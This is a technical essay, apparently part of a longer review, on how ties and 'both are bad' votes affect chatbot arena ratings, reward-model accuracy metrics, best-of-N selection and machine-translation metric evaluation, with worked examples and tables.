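Current work on prompts and ratings has mostly not examined how prompts affect ties. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lets each model's rating vary with features of the prompt, such as whether it involves code or creative writing. But its test on about 140,000 Arena votes leaves out ties, so it can't show whether prompt features explain them.

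New arenas still count a tie as half a win. *CoArena* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate computers, describes this as the standard approximation and recommends a separate tie parameter only when there are enough ties to estimate it. Its ballot also has a "both unacceptable" option. The site stores these votes under their own label because they are a judgement of quality, but counts them as ties in its ratings because the voter preferred neither agent.

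## Both-bad votes, and ballots with no tie option

A voter in an ordinary Arena battle can say that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. Arena's team added the both-bad option on 29 April 2023, according to Chen and colleagues. The site's first leaderboard came out four days later, so it probably included votes from before and after the change.

A both-bad vote means that the voter found neither answer acceptable. An ordinary tie doesn't show whether the answers were acceptable, because people can press "tie" for two excellent answers, two passable ones, or two poor ones that they chose not to mark as both bad.

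Both-bad votes are also weaker evidence that two answers are equal. Chen and colleagues model the voter as having a minimum acceptable quality, r. The voter presses "both are bad" whenever the answers' qualities, q_a and q_b, are both below r, however far apart they are. With a minimum of 6 out of 10, answers worth 5 and 1 get a both-bad vote, and so do two answers worth 3. In the first case, the vote doesn't record that the voter would have preferred the 5 to the 1.

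The choice of button can also affect the next battle. LMArena explained in 2025 that users could continue a conversation with two new models after voting. If one answer had won, both new models received it as context. After a tie or a both-bad vote, each new model received the previous answer from its own side. After a both-bad vote, the new models could thus start from different answers that the user had just rejected. About 30% of the votes in that dataset came after an earlier vote in the same conversation.

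### How common both-bad votes are

The tie rate given earlier for Arena is 20.4% in the paper by Ameli and colleagues, over a third in their slides, and 30% to 40% in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. These figures most likely differ because the higher ones include both-bad votes and the 20.4% does not.

Two sources list the two kinds of vote separately:

| Data | Battles | Ties | Both-bad | Together | Ties after removing both-bad |
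|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, May 2023 to August 2024 | 1.8 million | 18.7% | 17.0% | 35.7% | 22.5% |
| Search Arena, single-turn | 5,103 | 20.5% | 11.4% | 31.9% | 23.1% |

The first row comes from Chen and colleagues and the second from *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), which covers an early release of battles between models that search the web. In both rows, the total is above 30% only if it includes both-bad votes.

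The dataset from Chen and colleagues covers nearly the same period as the one from Ameli and colleagues, and both include 129 models. They have similar numbers of decided votes, 1.16 million and 1.09 million, but the Chen dataset has about 640,000 undecided votes and the Ameli dataset has only 280,000. One kind of undecided vote is therefore almost certainly missing from the Ameli dataset.

The missing votes are probably the both-bad ones, but this is an inference, because the paper lists only wins, losses and ties. Removing the both-bad votes from the larger dataset would leave a tie rate of 22.5%. Removing the ordinary ties instead would leave 20.9%, which is even closer to 20.4%, but it would be odd to discard the ordinary ties and call the both-bad votes "ties".

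### Four ways to score a both-bad vote

Suppose A plays B 100 times, and C plays D 100 times. A and C each win 45 battles and lose 25. The other 30 votes are 25 ties and 5 both-bad votes for A and B, but 5 ties and 25 both-bad votes for C and D. An analyst could score these records in four ways:

| Treatment of both-bad votes | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each model | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
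| Zero for each model | 57.5% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Exclusion | 60.5% | 39.5% | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Loss to an "acceptable answer" (rating above it) | +370 | +293 | +100 | +3 |

Ordinary ties count as half a win in every row.

Arena's early code and *CoArena* both use the first treatment. It gives the two pairs identical results, although users rejected both answers five times as often in the second. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares AI-written literature reviews, also merges ties and both-bad votes, but does so when testing an AI judge against expert labels. Its annotators label each pair on five dimensions, so a pair can be a tie on one and both-bad on another. The judge gets half a point for either label, whichever review it picked.

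Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database entry built from 128,287 Arena comparisons, uses the second treatment. A win scores 1, a tie 0.5, and a loss or a both-bad vote 0. This makes some sense because an unacceptable answer scores 0 whether its opponent was good or bad. If a both-bad vote counted as half a win for each model, the same answer would score 0 against a good opponent and 0.5 against a bad one. Scoring both-bad votes 0 instead of 0.5 lowers each model's average by half the both-bad share, which is 2.5 points for A and B and 12.5 points for C and D.

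These zeros work in an average but not in a Bradley-Terry fit, where each model's predicted total has to match the total it earned. C and D earned only 75 points in their 100 battles, while any pair of ratings predicts 100, so no ratings can fit. A program may still return an answer, but it depends on how the analyst laid out the data:

- In a table of wins, a 0–0 result adds nothing to either side, so the vote disappears.
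- With one row per battle, holding the first model's score, a 0 means that the first model lost. The second model gets a win that no voter gave it.
- With two rows per battle, one from each side, each model loses to the other once. The result is the same as a tie.

Elo does accept a 0–0 result. In the earlier example with ratings of 1300 and 1200 and a K of 4, the stronger model would lose 2.56 points and the weaker one 1.44. The gap would close by 1.12 points, as it would after a tie, but each model would end up 2 points lower than after a tie. Repeated 0–0 results would slowly lower the average rating on the site.

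### An "acceptable answer" as a competitor

The fourth treatment keeps the absolute judgement by adding an imaginary competitor. In *Human level representation?*, a user suggested counting each both-bad vote as a win for human intelligence over both models. The user later proposed a hypothetical "Perfect AI" with its own Elo score. "Acceptable answer" would be a closer name than either, because a voter who rejects both answers hasn't said that a person would do better or that only a perfect answer would be good enough.

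The proposal is also incomplete, because a competitor that always wins has no finite Bradley-Terry rating. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the documentation for a leaderboard of speech generators, describes a standard remedy of pulling every rating slightly towards the average. But this pull fades within a few hundred votes, and the imaginary competitor would win many thousands of votes.

The imaginary competitor therefore needs some losses too. If voters choose a winner only when the better answer is acceptable, as in the threshold model, each decided vote can also count as a win for the chosen answer over the imaginary competitor. The table's ratings use this rule, and they put A and B far above the acceptable level and D almost exactly at it.

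These ratings make weaker models look better than they are. D lost 45 battles to C, and some of those losing answers may have been unacceptable, but voters only said that C's answers were better. A ballot with a separate "acceptable" box for each answer would solve this, but it would take voters more work to fill in.

Voters' standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of both-bad votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Prompt difficulty, language and interface changes did not explain the rise, which also appeared when the same voter judged the same pair again.

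Models on the site improved over the same period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. Yet the both-bad share of all battles was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. If an "acceptable answer" were rated as a competitor, its rating would therefore have risen by roughly 220 points too.

A leaderboard could correct for changes in voters' standards by continuing to collect votes on some unchanged models. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change from other models' pairs, and correcting for it reduced the average rise in a model's both-bad share from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

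### Why exclusion suits a preference rating

In the same study, the extra both-bad votes that came with rising standards replaced decided votes, while the share of ordinary ties stayed the same. The stronger model's share of the remaining decided votes showed no trend in 2024, so the battles that turned into both-bad votes must have favoured it about as often as the battles that stayed decided. Counting each both-bad vote as half a win for each model therefore understates the stronger model's lead, while excluding these votes does not.

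Counting both-bad votes as half-wins, like ordinary ties, would also make unchanged models seem to converge when the both-bad share rises. Suppose one model leads another by 100 points in decided votes, and ordinary ties make up 18.7% of their battles. With a both-bad share of 15.5%, the gap would be 65 points. If that share rose to 23.3%, the gap would shrink to 57, even though the stronger model still won the same share of decided votes.

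This is good evidence for leaving both-bad votes out of a preference rating, but it comes from battles where the better answer was close to acceptable. Voters might really see two hopeless answers as equal. Excluding these votes also discards the information that voters found both answers bad. In the example, it makes C's lead look larger than A's, because it removes 25 undecided votes from one pair and only 5 from the other. A leaderboard that excludes both-bad votes should publish each model's both-bad rate beside its rating.

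### Ballots that force a choice

Many comparisons have no tie option. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, note that annotators who label preference data for reward models must conventionally choose one of the two answers. In one example from such a dataset, a person asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The annotator had to choose between them, although ten reward models trained on the dataset gave the two answers almost the same score on average.

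Forced-choice results depend on how undecided people vote. If they pick at random, the expected result is the half-win rate, w + t/2. Liu and colleagues calculate the error in estimated strengths when preferences follow the Rao-Kupper model but an analyst fits Bradley-Terry to the forced choices. The estimated gap between two models is always too small, but by at most log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), where ν is the Rao-Kupper tie parameter. If ν is 2, that limit is 39 points on Arena's scale, however far apart the models are.

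Random picks by voters with no preference also add noise. For two evenly matched models, the variance of a single vote's score is 1/4 with forced choices and (1 − t)/4 with a tie button, where t is the share of votes that are ties and each tie counts as half a win. If 35.7% of voters have no preference, a forced ballot needs about 1.56 times as many votes for the same precision.

If undecided people skip the vote instead, the result is the tie-excluded rate, w/(w + l). People may also favour whichever answer comes first, which would bias the result unless the order is random. Neither effect can be detected from wins and losses alone, which TTS Arena uses for its ratings. For example, two voices would each score 50% whether nobody could tell them apart or listeners were evenly divided between them.

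### Arena's mixture of ballots since May 2026

Arena now combines both kinds of vote. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. It announced on 12 May that these votes would count towards the leaderboards and that it would gradually add those collected since March. Users can skip the vote, but Arena doesn't use the skips, so every counted vote from a direct chat is a win for model A or model B.

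The announcement says that the change greatly increased daily votes and narrowed the confidence intervals, and that the new battles have longer, harder prompts and more coding. The team found that votes were biased towards the model on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the earlier answers in the chat. It corrected for both biases in the text, vision, search and document arenas. The announcement mentions no correction for the missing ties and no measurement of their effect on rating gaps.

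In principle, the new votes should widen the gaps. Votes from ordinary battles compress the scale if ties count as half-wins, while decisive votes do not, provided that undecided users skip. Suppose one model leads another by 100 points in decided votes, and 35.7% of ordinary battles end in a tie or a both-bad vote that Arena counts as half a win for each model. The rating gap would then depend on the share of votes from direct chats:

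| Share of votes from direct chats | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63 |
| 30% | 74 |
| 50% | 81 |
| 100% | 100 |

These figures are hypothetical, since the announcement doesn't give the share of votes from direct chats. The effect would be smaller if Arena already excludes both-bad votes. It would disappear if undecided users picked at random instead of skipping, because random picks narrow the gap just as half-wins do. The bias towards the left-hand model may mean that some undecided users do pick a side, though it could have other causes.

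The gaps probably wouldn't all widen by the same proportion. Close pairs tend to tie more often, and when Lee counted Arena's ties as half-votes instead of dropping them, the smallest margins of victory fell. Bakshi and colleagues found that versions of the same model tie especially often, so the gaps between them could widen more than most. A new model could also appear further ahead of its predecessor than an older model did, just because more of its votes came from direct chats.

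Arena's existing corrections can't remove this effect. A correction for position adds the same amount to the left-hand model's advantage in every direct-chat battle. Missing ties scale up the difference between the models, so a correction for them would have to multiply the rating difference in those battles by a separate number, much as *am-ELO* does for individual voters. Another option is to fit a statistical model with a tie probability to the ordinary battles and a plain win-loss model to the direct chats, using one set of ratings for both.

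Arena could test for the effect by rating the same models separately on direct-chat votes and ordinary battle votes, using similar prompts from the same months. Wider gaps between models in the direct-chat ratings would be consistent with the missing ties. If the gaps then matched after Arena dropped ties and both-bad votes from the ordinary battles, the difference in ballots would be the likely cause.

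## When the reward model itself gives a tie

If a benchmark labels one of two answers as better but the reward model gives both the same score, the model is neither right nor wrong, and researchers must decide how to count the pair.

### Three ways to calculate accuracy

Suppose every label names a better answer, and the model is right on a share c of the pairs and ties on a share t. Its accuracy could then be any of three numbers:

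- strict accuracy, c, which counts a tie as wrong
- half-credit accuracy, c + t/2
- decided-only accuracy, c/(1 − t), which leaves ties out

A reward model that is right on 50 pairs in 100, wrong on 20 and tied on 30 has an accuracy of 50% if ties count as wrong, 65% if each tie counts as half right, and 71% if ties are excluded. These are the wins-only, half-win and tie-excluded win rates, applied to a judge instead of a competitor.

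A tie between the right answer and one other gets half credit, the average result of a coin toss. If the right answer shares the top score with k − 1 others, the model gets 1/k credit. For example, suppose a model scores four answers 8, 8, 8 and 5. If the right answer is one of the 8s, a random choice among the top three picks it a third of the time, so the model gets 1/3. If the right answer is the 5, the model gets nothing. A model that gave all four answers the same score on every prompt would get 25%, which is also the expected score from random guessing on most of *RewardBench 2*.

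The accuracy expected from guessing also depends on the formula. A model that ties on a share t of pairs and picks at random on the rest is expected to score 50% on half-credit and decided-only accuracy, but (1 − t)/2 on strict accuracy, so a strict accuracy below 50% is not always worse than guessing.

### Nine video reward models, ranked three ways

The video benchmark by Li and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. Their main results use strict accuracy, and an appendix gives decided-only accuracy, which they describe as the usual choice in published reward-model benchmarks. They don't give half-credit accuracy, but it follows from the other two. Each model's rank is in brackets:

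| Reward model | Tie rate | Strict | Half-credit (calculated) | Decided-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% (1) | 73.5% (1) | 73.6% (1) |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% (2) | 69.7% (2) | 69.7% (5) |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 2% | 68.4% (3) | 69.4% (4) | 69.8% (4) |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 2% | 68.1% (4) | 69.0% (5) | 69.5% (6) |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% (5) | 69.5% (3) | 70.3% (3) |
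| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5% (6) | 67.0% (7) | 67.5% (7) |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% (7) | 68.6% (6) | 71.3% (2) |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% (8) | 61.2% (8) | 64.8% (8) |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% (9) | 50.1% (9) | 50.7% (9) |

VisionReward moves from seventh place to second when ties are left out. PickScore falls from second to fifth, although its accuracy stays the same, because three models with more ties move past it. Half-credit accuracy puts VideoReward clearly first and VisionReward sixth, but the models in second to sixth place are within 1.1 points of each other. With 8,000 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the order of those five is uncertain.

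LiFT is last on every measure, but the three figures give different impressions of it. Its strict accuracy of 19.5% is about what guessing would produce, because it decides only 39% of the pairs and guessing on those would score 19.4%. Reversing its verdicts would therefore not help, whereas reversing those of a model with 19.5% accuracy and no ties would make it right 80.5% of the time. VideoScore2 also has a strict accuracy below 50%, but it is right on about 65% of the pairs it decides, so its scores contain some information.

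The same problem affects one of the paper's main findings. In one of the eight types of pair, the worse video is the original with its segments in the wrong order. Li and colleagues report that six of the nine reward models were at or below chance on these pairs, taking chance to be 50%. If ties get half credit, only four are below 50%. VideoScore v1 rises from 49.5% to about 55%, and VideoScore2 from 38.2% to about 53%. The broader finding still holds, since even VideoReward was right on only 61% of these pairs, while human raters got all of them right.

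Decided-only accuracy also depends on how it is averaged across pair types. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of each of eight types, and the published averages weight the types equally. The table gives VisionReward 71.3%, but c/(1 − t), which pools all the decided pairs, gives 58.0/0.788, or 73.6%. Pooling gives the easy types more weight because VisionReward ties much more often on hard pairs. It tied on about 42% of the pairs with reordered segments, but on only 3% of those in which a smaller video generator made the worse clip.

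VideoReward's pooled figure is also 73.6%, so pooling would give VisionReward the same score. Strict and half-credit accuracy don't have this problem, because every type keeps all 1,000 of its pairs.

A programming mistake can lead to a fourth result. Many functions that find the highest score return the first one when several are equal. If the data file always lists the better answer first, every tie counts as correct and the reported accuracy is c + t. With this mistake, LiFT would lead this benchmark with about 81%, ahead of VisionReward with 79%. Running the scoring code on a model that gives every answer the same score can reveal the problem. The result should be 0% for strict accuracy or 50% for half credit, but the mistake would make it 100%.

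### Coarse scales and missing preferences

The tie rates in the table mostly reflect how finely each model scores. PickScore and VideoReward each produced about 15,000 different scores for the benchmark's 15,047 clips, while LiFT produced ten and gave 40% of the clips the same score, 0.9. Two clips chosen at random would have the same LiFT score about 26% of the time. LiFT tied 61% of the benchmark's pairs because the two clips in a pair share a prompt and most of their content.

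Li and colleagues count a tie as wrong because the reward model has failed to rank a pair that people can tell apart. Their human raters, who could also declare ties, agreed with the label on 347 of 360 pairs. This is a good reason to treat a tie as a failure, but it doesn't show that a tie is as bad as a wrong verdict, and strict accuracy counts them the same.

Strict accuracy also depends on how researchers read a model's output. Li and colleagues tested two general-purpose models as judges, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, by asking each for a digit from 0 to 9. They scored each clip by averaging all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of using the digit it wrote. A judge that put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 would score the clip at 7.4. Fewer than 1% of pairs tied with this method.

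With the written digit as the score, GPT-4.1 tied on 17% to 20% of pairs in small samples, and Qwen3-VL tied on 47% to 54%. If Qwen3-VL tied that often on the whole benchmark, its strict accuracy could not exceed about 53%, compared with the reported 69.3%. Asking it for a score with two decimals didn't help, because it used only nine different values and still tied on 54% of pairs. A model can therefore lose many points of strict accuracy because of its output format, even if its probabilities distinguish the answers well.

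Averaging several scores, which removed most ties in *IRPM*, has a similar effect on accuracy. The paper's largest reward model, with 32 billion parameters, tied on 5.0% of the pairs in the original RewardBench, a widely used set of about 3,000 tests. Averaging eight scores per answer cut this to 0.13% and raised half-credit accuracy from 87.3% to 91.2%. The other two measures can be estimated from these figures:

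| RewardBench accuracy | One score | Average of eight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 84.8% | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| Half-credit (published) | 87.3% | 91.2% | 3.9 points |
| Decided-only | 89.3% | 91.3% | 2.0 points |

The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the formula. *IRPM* gives the relatively high tie rate as one key reason why averaging helps. On RewardBench, ties can explain at most 2.4 of the 3.9 points, because resolving a tie correctly adds only half a mark. The rest must come from pairs that the model ranked wrongly with a single score. The same is true on two of the other test sets, RM-Bench and the part of the PPE benchmark that has verifiable answers.

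On JudgeBench and the human-preference part of PPE, the gains were small enough that removing ties could account for all of them. On the PPE pairs, averaging removed ties on 10.4% of pairs and added 1.8 points. If the model's choices on already decided pairs did not change, it resolved about two thirds of its ties correctly.

The tie rule also matters when researchers compare their results with published ones, as *IRPM* does. Its single-score result on RewardBench is 87.3%, ahead of the 86.0% reported for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, another reward model. If ties were counted as wrong, its result would drop to 84.8%, behind DeepSeek-GRM-27B. The 87.3% and 86.0% figures are comparable only if both sets of researchers treated ties the same way, or if DeepSeek-GRM-27B rarely ties.

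### When human raters tie as well

A coarse scale can also make people look less accurate. *ReactionBench* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people watching videos, such as film trailers. AI models and human raters scored how strongly the viewer reacted at two to five marked moments. To test a human rater, the researchers used the other raters' average score as the label. They dropped pairs of moments with equal labels and gave half credit when the predicted scores tied.

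By this measure, a human rater was right 60.7% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 58.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. But the human raters used a scale from 0 to 3, and the AI models used one from 0 to 100. In 536 of 956 cases, the human rater gave every moment in the video the same score, which counts as exactly 50%. In the other 420 cases, the human rater was right 77.2% of the time and Gemini 59.7%.

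The first comparison fits when someone has to pick the stronger reaction every time using only these scores. The second better shows how well people can judge a difference when they report one. Some of the gap could arise because raters give different scores when the difference is obvious. But Gemini was hardly more accurate in those 420 cases than overall, so they don't seem to have been much easier for it.

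The AI models tied more often when they scored each moment in a separate call. Gemini gave every moment the same score in 9 of 250 videos, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 59. Zhao and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well each model's order of the moments matched the human order. The correlation is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. It is undefined when all the scores are equal, so the researchers set it to 0 in those cases. This is equivalent to half credit, because a random order has an average correlation of 0.

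Leaving out the tied videos instead raised Qwen3.5-9B's average from 0.255 to 0.334 and Gemini's from 0.316 to 0.328, and Gemini fell from second to fourth of seven models. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the change in order means little. The paper's main finding, that scoring moments separately gives better results than scoring them together, held for all seven models with or without the tied videos.

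A different output format can rule out ties. In the paper's matching task, the model answers with a single letter to identify which of four video clips a person was reacting to.

### What each measure rewards

Suppose a reward model would be right on 95% of 60 easy pairs and on 60% of 40 hard ones. If it decides them all, it gets 81 right out of 100, and all three measures give 81%. If it ties on every hard pair instead, the results are:

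- strict accuracy: 57%
- half-credit accuracy: 77%
- decided-only accuracy: 95%

The reward model's decided-only accuracy rises by 14 points although the model has become less useful. A tie on a pair raises this accuracy whenever the model's chance of getting that pair right is lower than its accuracy on the other pairs it decides. A developer could exploit this by rounding scores until only large differences remain. Publishing the tie rate beside the accuracy would reveal the extra ties.

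Strict accuracy has the opposite weakness. Guessing scores better on average than giving a tie, so a developer can raise the score by adding a tiny random number to every output. This breaks each tie at random and leaves every other verdict unchanged. On average, it would raise LiFT from 19.5% to about 50%. If only VisionReward's developers did it, their model would move from seventh place to third, narrowly ahead of UnifiedReward-Flex-9B, without judging videos any better.

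Breaking ties at random doesn't change half-credit accuracy on average, and adding ties on purpose doesn't raise it as long as the model would otherwise pick correctly at least half the time. This makes half credit the hardest of the three to exploit. However, a model that ties on every pair scores 50%, which could look respectable to a reader who doesn't know that random guessing scores the same.

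Exam designers have a similar rule called negative marking. In a prompt from *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of scoring schemes for multiple-choice tests, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1/(N − 1) points and abstaining earns 0, where N is the number of choices. With four choices, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, so a random guess earns nothing on average. With two choices, a wrong answer loses a full point. If a tie counts as abstaining, the average score is the share right minus the share wrong, which equals 2 × (c + t/2) − 1. Negative marking on pairs therefore ranks models in the same order as half-credit accuracy.

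The exam prompt includes the scoring rule, so the model can use it to decide whether to risk an answer. A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't choose to tie in this way, so the incentives act mainly on the people who design its output and report its accuracy. The ties in these studies look like side effects of coarse scales, and none of the papers reports deliberate rounding or added noise.

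The other two measures still have uses. Decided-only accuracy helps when another judge handles the ties. A company might use VisionReward for the 79% of pairs it scores differently and pay people to judge the other 21%. The company would need to know both the tie rate and the accuracy on the decided pairs. Strict accuracy suits a system that acts only when one answer is clearly ahead, such as one that replaces a draft only if the new version scores higher.

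### What ties cost when choosing an answer

In best-of-N selection, a program generates N answers to a prompt, has a reward model or LLM judge score each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. If several answers share that score, the program picks one of them at random. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the returned answer has an average quality of about 0.74, the same as picking at random without a judge.

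He measures the loss with the recovery rate, which is the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves. A random pick between two answers has, on average, a quality halfway between theirs. Compared with that, the right choice gains half the difference in quality, the wrong choice loses half, and a tie changes nothing. If the difference were the same in every pair, the recovery rate would be the share of right choices minus the share of wrong ones, which is the negative-marking score, or twice the half-credit accuracy minus 1.

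Landesberg's comparison of two ways to use GPT-5 on the same 7,000 pairs fits this formula:

| Method | Tie rate | Decided-only | Half-credit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The formula gives recovery rates of 21.0% and 61.2%. These are suspiciously close to the reported rates, because GPT-5 was more accurate on pairs with a large quality gap, which should have pushed recovery above the formula's value. Landesberg may have calculated recovery from the agreement rates. Either way, the two methods look fairly similar in decided-only accuracy, where they differ by 6 points. They differ by 20 points in half-credit accuracy, which gives a much better idea of how many good choices were lost to ties.

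When scoring four answers per prompt, GPT-5 gave the highest score to more than one answer on 99% of the 5,000 prompts in the main test. It could still rule out some weak answers, and it picked the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Its recovery rate was 21.0%.

Direct comparison didn't reliably solve this. Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers and select the overall winner:

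| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Direct comparison did worse with both judges and used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that determine the cost). The samples are small, and these 40 prompts were probably not typical, since GPT-5's recovery rate of 79.8% with separate scores is nearly four times its rate in the main test. Even so, the large gain on pairs may not carry over to larger sets of answers. Removing a tie helps only if the new verdict is right often enough.

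Landesberg also tested whether coarse scores were the cause by rounding GPT-5's scores to 20 levels. The tie rate went from 65.1% to 65.2%, and recovery stayed at 20.7%. He concludes that coarseness isn't the full explanation. But GPT-5 already used only about 20 different values, so the rounding changed almost nothing, and we can learn little from the test about what a finer scale would do.

His experiment with repeated scoring is a better test. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties did not lead to better choices. Repeated scoring also took 20 calls per prompt instead of four. Rescoring only the top two answers when they were close reached 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 calls.

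Another result shows why decided-only accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of use. Landesberg adjusted the scores of five judges with a statistical model that also took each answer's length into account. This broke many ties. On average, recovery rose by 2.6 points, while agreement on decided pairs fell by 3.7 points. The verdicts on former ties were less accurate than the old verdicts but better than picking at random. A developer who looked at decided-only accuracy alone would therefore have rejected a change that improved the judges' choices.

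## When the correct label is a tie

The video pairs in the last section were each built to have one better clip. When people compare real answers, they often see no difference, which is why many datasets contain label ties. Most reward models almost never give two different answers exactly the same score, so researchers have to decide how much credit to give a model on a pair that people called equal.

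### Dropping label ties or keeping them

The simplest choice is to drop the pairs labeled as ties and calculate accuracy on the rest. The alternative is to keep them and score three outcomes: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. Three-way accuracy is the share of all pairs on which the model's outcome matches the label.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers and label 30 pairs as ties. A reward model that never predicts a tie picks the better answer in 56 of the other 70 pairs. Its accuracy is 56/70, or 80%, if we exclude the ties, and 56/100, or 56%, if we include them. Even if it ranked all 70 pairs correctly, its accuracy with ties included would be only 70%.

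A tie threshold gives the model a way to declare ties. Suppose the researchers treat two answers as tied whenever their scores differ by less than 0.1. This catches 18 of the 30 label ties, but it also turns 10 correct preferences and 6 wrong ones into ties:

| Model's output | People prefer one answer | People call it a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Right preference | 46 | – |
| Wrong preference | 8 | 12 |
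| Tie | 16 | 18 |

The model is now right on 46 + 18 = 64 pairs, so its three-way accuracy is 64%. That is 8 points higher than before, because it now gets 18 label ties right but gets 10 preferences wrong that it previously had right. The 6 wrong preferences that became ties don't change the accuracy, because they are still wrong.

On the 70 pairs with a preferred answer, the same threshold changes accuracy from 80% to 66% under strict scoring, 77% under half-credit scoring and 85% under decided-only scoring. A developer could therefore report the threshold as an improvement or a setback, depending on the scoring method.

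Researchers can also keep the label ties but give half a point for each, whichever answer the model picks, as *LitReview Arena* does. The model without a threshold would then score (56 + 15)/100, or 71%. This ranks models that never tie in the same order as dropping the label ties does, because it pulls every score towards 50% by the same proportion.

The best way to handle label ties depends on how people will use the reward model. In best-of-N selection, it doesn't matter which of two equally good answers is picked, so dropping label ties is reasonable. But during training, the language model learns from every difference in score, including ones people don't care about. If a reward model always prefers the longer of two equally good answers, training will make answers longer. An LLM judge with the same bias could create a leaderboard gap between two equally good models.

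The 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench compared GPT-4's verdicts on first-turn answers with those of human experts. They agreed on 85% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 66% when ties were included, with contradictory verdicts from GPT-4 counted as ties. The human experts agreed with each other on 81% and 63%, respectively.

Part of the drop in agreement comes from the extra option, since random verdicts would agree 50% of the time with two outcomes and 33% with three. But people also seem to agree less about ties than about winners. If two experts agree on 81% of the pairs where both pick a winner and on 63% of all pairs, they must agree on fewer than 63% of the pairs that at least one of them calls a tie. A model that misses many of the ties in the labels may be no worse at identifying them than a second human rater.

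Some newer reward-model benchmarks, including VideoGen-RewardBench and Omni-RewardBench, report accuracy both with and without label ties. Readers also need the share of label ties, because it determines how high a model that never predicts a tie can score when ties are included.

### Lessons from machine translation

Machine translation researchers have faced this problem for more than a decade. WMT, an annual workshop, tests automatic metrics, programs that score translations much as reward models score answers. It compares each metric's scores with human scores for the same translations.

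*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) argues that WMT's usual measures handled ties badly. It uses the workshop's 2022 data, in which expert translators marked the errors in each translation. In the English–German set, 53% of the pairs of translations had equal human scores, and in 40% neither translation had any errors. Such ties should become more common as translation systems improve.

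They propose a version of three-way accuracy that they call pairwise accuracy. It sorts all pairs into five groups:

- C: the metric and the human scores rank the pair the same way
- D: they rank it in opposite ways
- T_h: only the human scores tie
- T_m: only the metric's scores tie
- T_hm: both tie

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the first and last groups:

acc_eq = (C + T_hm)/(C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

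With the tie threshold, the earlier example has C = 46, D = 8, T_h = 12, T_m = 16 and T_hm = 18, which gives the same 64%.

Until 2020, WMT instead used versions of Kendall's τ that left out label ties. These versions differ only in how they treat prediction ties, and each equals twice one of the accuracies from the last section, minus 1:

| WMT years | Formula | Matching accuracy | Example, no threshold | Example, with threshold |
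|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (C − D − T_m)/(C + D + T_m) | Strict | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 2013 | (C − D)/(C + D) | Decided-only | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2014–2016 | (C − D)/(C + D + T_m) | Half-credit | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The workshop changed how it scored prediction ties several times. In 2021 and 2022 it used τ_b, a standard version from 1945 that divides C − D by √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)). None of the four versions directly rewards a metric for matching a human tie.

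Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it matches all six tied pairs and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. A second metric scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it ranks the nine decided pairs correctly but misses every tie. Pairwise accuracy is 93% for the first metric and 60% for the second. The three formulas in the table give the first metric 0.78 and the second a perfect 1, while τ_b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77.

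### How ties could inflate a score

Breaking ties at random raises the score under the strict formula, which is the weakness described in the last section. MaTESe, a metric that looks for errors in a translation and often gives equal scores, had a strict τ of −0.459 on the English–German data. Deutsch and colleagues found that breaking its ties at random would raise this to about 0.15 without making the metric any better at judging translations.

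With τ_b, a developer could gain by adding ties instead. WMT calculated τ_b separately for the translations of each source segment and averaged the results. If a metric gives every translation of a segment the same score, τ_b is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, and the segment drops out of the average. A developer could therefore remove a metric's hardest segments from its average by making it tie all their translations.

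Deutsch and colleagues showed that this would work. They sorted the scores of Metric-X, one of the two best metrics in the 2022 competition, into a few equal-width ranges. Translations of similar quality then tied, the average included fewer segments, and τ_b rose substantially.

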